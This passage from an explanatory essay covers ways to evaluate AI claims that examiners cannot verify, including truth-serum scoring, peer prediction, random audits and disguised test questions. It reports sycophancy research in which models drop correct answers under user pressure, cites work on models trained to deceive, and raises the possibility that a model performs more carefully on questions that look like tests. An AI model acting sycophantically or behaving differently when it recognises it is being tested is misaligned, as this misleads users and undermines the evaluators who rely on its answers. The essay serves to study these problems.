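The examiner has to choose the option at random. Specialists who choose for themselves will probably rule out the most obviously wrong option, which the model also avoids. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes always fall on the one tempting wrong option. If specialists rule out that option a tenth of the time instead of a third, *q* is only 3% and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%.

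The specialists also have to be right. Suppose a model is always correct, but 5% of the options specialists rule out are in fact correct. The model will choose the ruled-out option on 5% of the questions, so the formula will give it an accuracy of 85%. It will lose all 15 points for above-expert claims that were correct. A model that shared the specialists' mistakes would choose other options on those questions and lose no points.

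Finally, the formula assumes that exactly one option is correct. Historical events often have several causes, and strategic advice rarely comes as a list of options. If the town's inhabitants left for a reason that isn't on the list, a model that picks at random from the four options is always wrong. But it still avoids the ruled-out option three times in four, so the formula gives it an accuracy of 25%.

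### Scoring answers against other answers

If nobody can rule out any answer, an examiner can still compare respondents' answers with one another. Rewarding agreement would encourage respondents to give the answer they expect to be most popular. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, that instead rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

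log (share who gave this answer / share that respondents predicted)

where the prediction is a kind of average over all respondents. Suppose that 40% of historians say the alliance system was the main cause of the First World War, but they had predicted 25%. Those who said yes score log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and those who said no score log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. The minority answer wins because it is more common than people expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so nobody gains by distorting those.

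The incentive to be honest arises because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that either 30% or 70% of historians hold a certain view and considers both equally likely. A historian who holds the view will expect 58% of her colleagues to share it, while one who doesn't will expect 42% to hold it. Each therefore expects her own answer to be more common than the group predicts. If the others are honest, her expected score is 0.07 for giving her real opinion and −0.22 for giving the opposite one.

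*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* applied Prelec's idea to language models in 2023. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train a model out of sycophancy, the habit of adopting whatever view the user expresses. The model answered each true/false question several times, and the researchers treated these answers as if they came from a group of respondents. When users pressed the model to change its answers, it changed 23% of them before training and 4% afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, even though the researchers had not used the correct answers in training.

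The training worked because the model already tended to favour the right answers and had been abandoning them to please users. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the method draws out what the model believes, which may be false. So it helps if a model knows more than experts but tells them what they want to hear, and doesn't help if the model believes a wrong answer.

Collusion is also a problem. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a group can't raise the main part of its score above the honest level by agreeing in advance on a symmetric answering rule. But a group can collude without lowering its scores. If all the respondents swap yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, every score stays the same. In the researchers' version of the scoring rule, a group's scores also always add up to zero, so respondents who all give one agreed answer and predict it perfectly do as well on average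 as honest ones.

People can share a mistake without having agreed to. If 95% of a profession believes something false and everyone knows it, their predictions of how common each answer is will match the actual answers, and both answers will score about zero. The 5% who are right can win only if people underestimate how many of them there are, and a growing group of cranks could win the same way. A single model that has discovered something new adds only one answer to the group.

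Peer prediction, a related approach, scores an answer by how much it helps to predict another answer. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a language model, called the expert, estimate how likely a second model was to give a particular answer, then estimate again after reading a first model's answer. If the probability rises from 20% to 50%, the first model scores log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. A well-informed answer should help to predict what others will say, including their errors, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

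The expert doesn't have to know the answer. Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.135 billion parameters to train one about 60 times as large that had been trained to deceive, and this restored most of the truthfulness it had lost. Models that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times as large.

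That is encouraging for judging a model that knows more than its examiners, but Qiu and colleagues could measure success only because they had the correct answers. Their main proof also assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. If these beliefs differ, the guarantee is only approximate and needs a large and varied group.

Models that learned the same false account of a war from the same books will predict one another's answers well. A model with the correct account could still score highly if the expert can use its answer to predict the others' mistakes. But an expert that learned from the same books may treat the correct answer as merely unusual and fail to predict those mistakes from it.

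Choosing judges because they agree with each other calls for similar caution. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five models as judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two judges that can run on local computers agreed with two commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. No expert had yet graded the answers, and DeShong and colleagues stress that all the judges could share a bias that only independent grading by experts would reveal.

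### Checking a random few at great expense

Some questions seem unanswerable only because answering them is too expensive. In a random audit, the examiner picks a small number of a model's claims at random and spends whatever it takes to settle them. For a historical claim, this might mean sending two researchers to the archives for a month without showing them the model's argument.

Suppose the examiner checks 300 claims and finds no errors. If 1% of all the claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be only 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The examiner can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. One error would raise this limit to about 1.6%, and two to about 2.1%. In general, a sample of *n* claims without an error gives a limit of about 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 checks without an error to show that fewer than one claim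 in a thousand is wrong.

This calculation does not depend on how the model works or how persuasive it is. But the examiner has to draw the sample after the model has answered, so that nobody can take special care over the sampled claims.

The result applies only to the set of claims the examiner sampled from, not to the model's successor or to another subject. Even within that set, an audit can miss a small group that matters. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, and the only wrong ones are the 50 that contradict the experts. A random sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of including none of those 50, in which case the audit would find no errors even though the model was wrong every time it contradicted the experts. An examiner who cares about those claims should list them separately and, since there are only 50, check them all.

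An audit also has to settle every claim it samples. If the researchers confirm 270 claims and can't decide the other 30, the examiner can't leave those out, because they may be the ones on which the model is least reliable. If all 30 were wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 13% instead of 1%. A claim that nobody could settle, however much they spent, would always be among the undecided ones, so an audit can't measure its accuracy.

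### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

For claims like these, the main evidence left is the model's record on other questions. There is good reason to expect some of the skill it shows there to carry over, because explaining why a war began and forecasting next month's election both require finding sources, weighing them and noticing when they conflict. People already judge human experts this way. If laboratory tests keep confirming a historian's dates for old manuscripts, we have some reason to trust her account of who wrote them and why.

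Training on one task can also improve a model's performance on others. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned from demonstrations to update probabilities based on evidence, and then did better on new tasks. But researchers could score those new tasks, so the experiment shows only that skill carries over from one checkable task to another.

One reason for doubt is that checkable questions differ in kind from the rest. Potash's test is a small example. Some items stated every probability as a number, while others used words such as "usually". All had exact answers because a program had generated the underlying numbers. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on the simpler numerical items. Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the most consistent there, but on the hardest verbal items only Claude Haiku 5.5 contradicted itself more.

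The models were also less accurate on verbal items. Across the seven models, the average error was like saying 52% when the truth is 50% on items with numbers, and like saying 67% when the truth is 50% on verbal items. Some of that difference arises because the models and the program attach different numbers to "usually". Still, an examiner who used only the simpler numerical items could not have predicted which models would contradict themselves on the verbal ones, and requests for strategic advice are mostly verbal.

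An improvement on one test also may not carry over to a closely related one. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Serious contradictions between its answers to a question and to the opposite question fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious contradictions between its answers to two wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-6 Astra also did far worse on the open Erdős conjectures than on First Proof's recently solved problems. Answers to both sets of problems could be checked, and a question whose answer can't be checked may differ from both sets far more than the sets differ from each other.

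A second reason for doubt is that developers can reward a model for being right only where they know the answer. Elsewhere they often reward human approval, which made wrong answers more convincing in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A model could therefore learn to answer mathematics questions correctly while telling users what they want to hear about history, and its mathematics scores would not reveal the difference. Mytsyk and colleagues cite studies that found sycophancy strongest when people ask for advice or raise subjective or political questions. Users also find answers hardest to check in these cases.

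A model may also learn to tell the two kinds of question apart. A multiple-choice question looks like a test in a way that a request for advice about a merger doesn't. If training rewarded accuracy only on questions that look like tests, the model might work more carefully on those, without any intention to deceive. Adding more ordinary test questions would not expose this, because the model would recognise them too.

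An examiner could try questions that look uncheckable but have a hidden answer. For example, the examiner could ask the model to explain the reasons for a government decision whose cabinet papers an archive will soon release. Or the examiner could ask it to recommend one of two sales strategies to a company that has already tried both in randomly chosen regions and kept the results secret. The examiner would word these questions like everyday requests and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ordinary tests.

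If the model were right on 90% of the ordinary questions and 60% of the disguised ones, 100 questions of each kind would easily reveal the gap. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take about 700 of each, and good disguised questions are rare. They may also be easier than the questions they stand in for, because somebody kept the documents or ran the trial, which may have given the model more to learn from.
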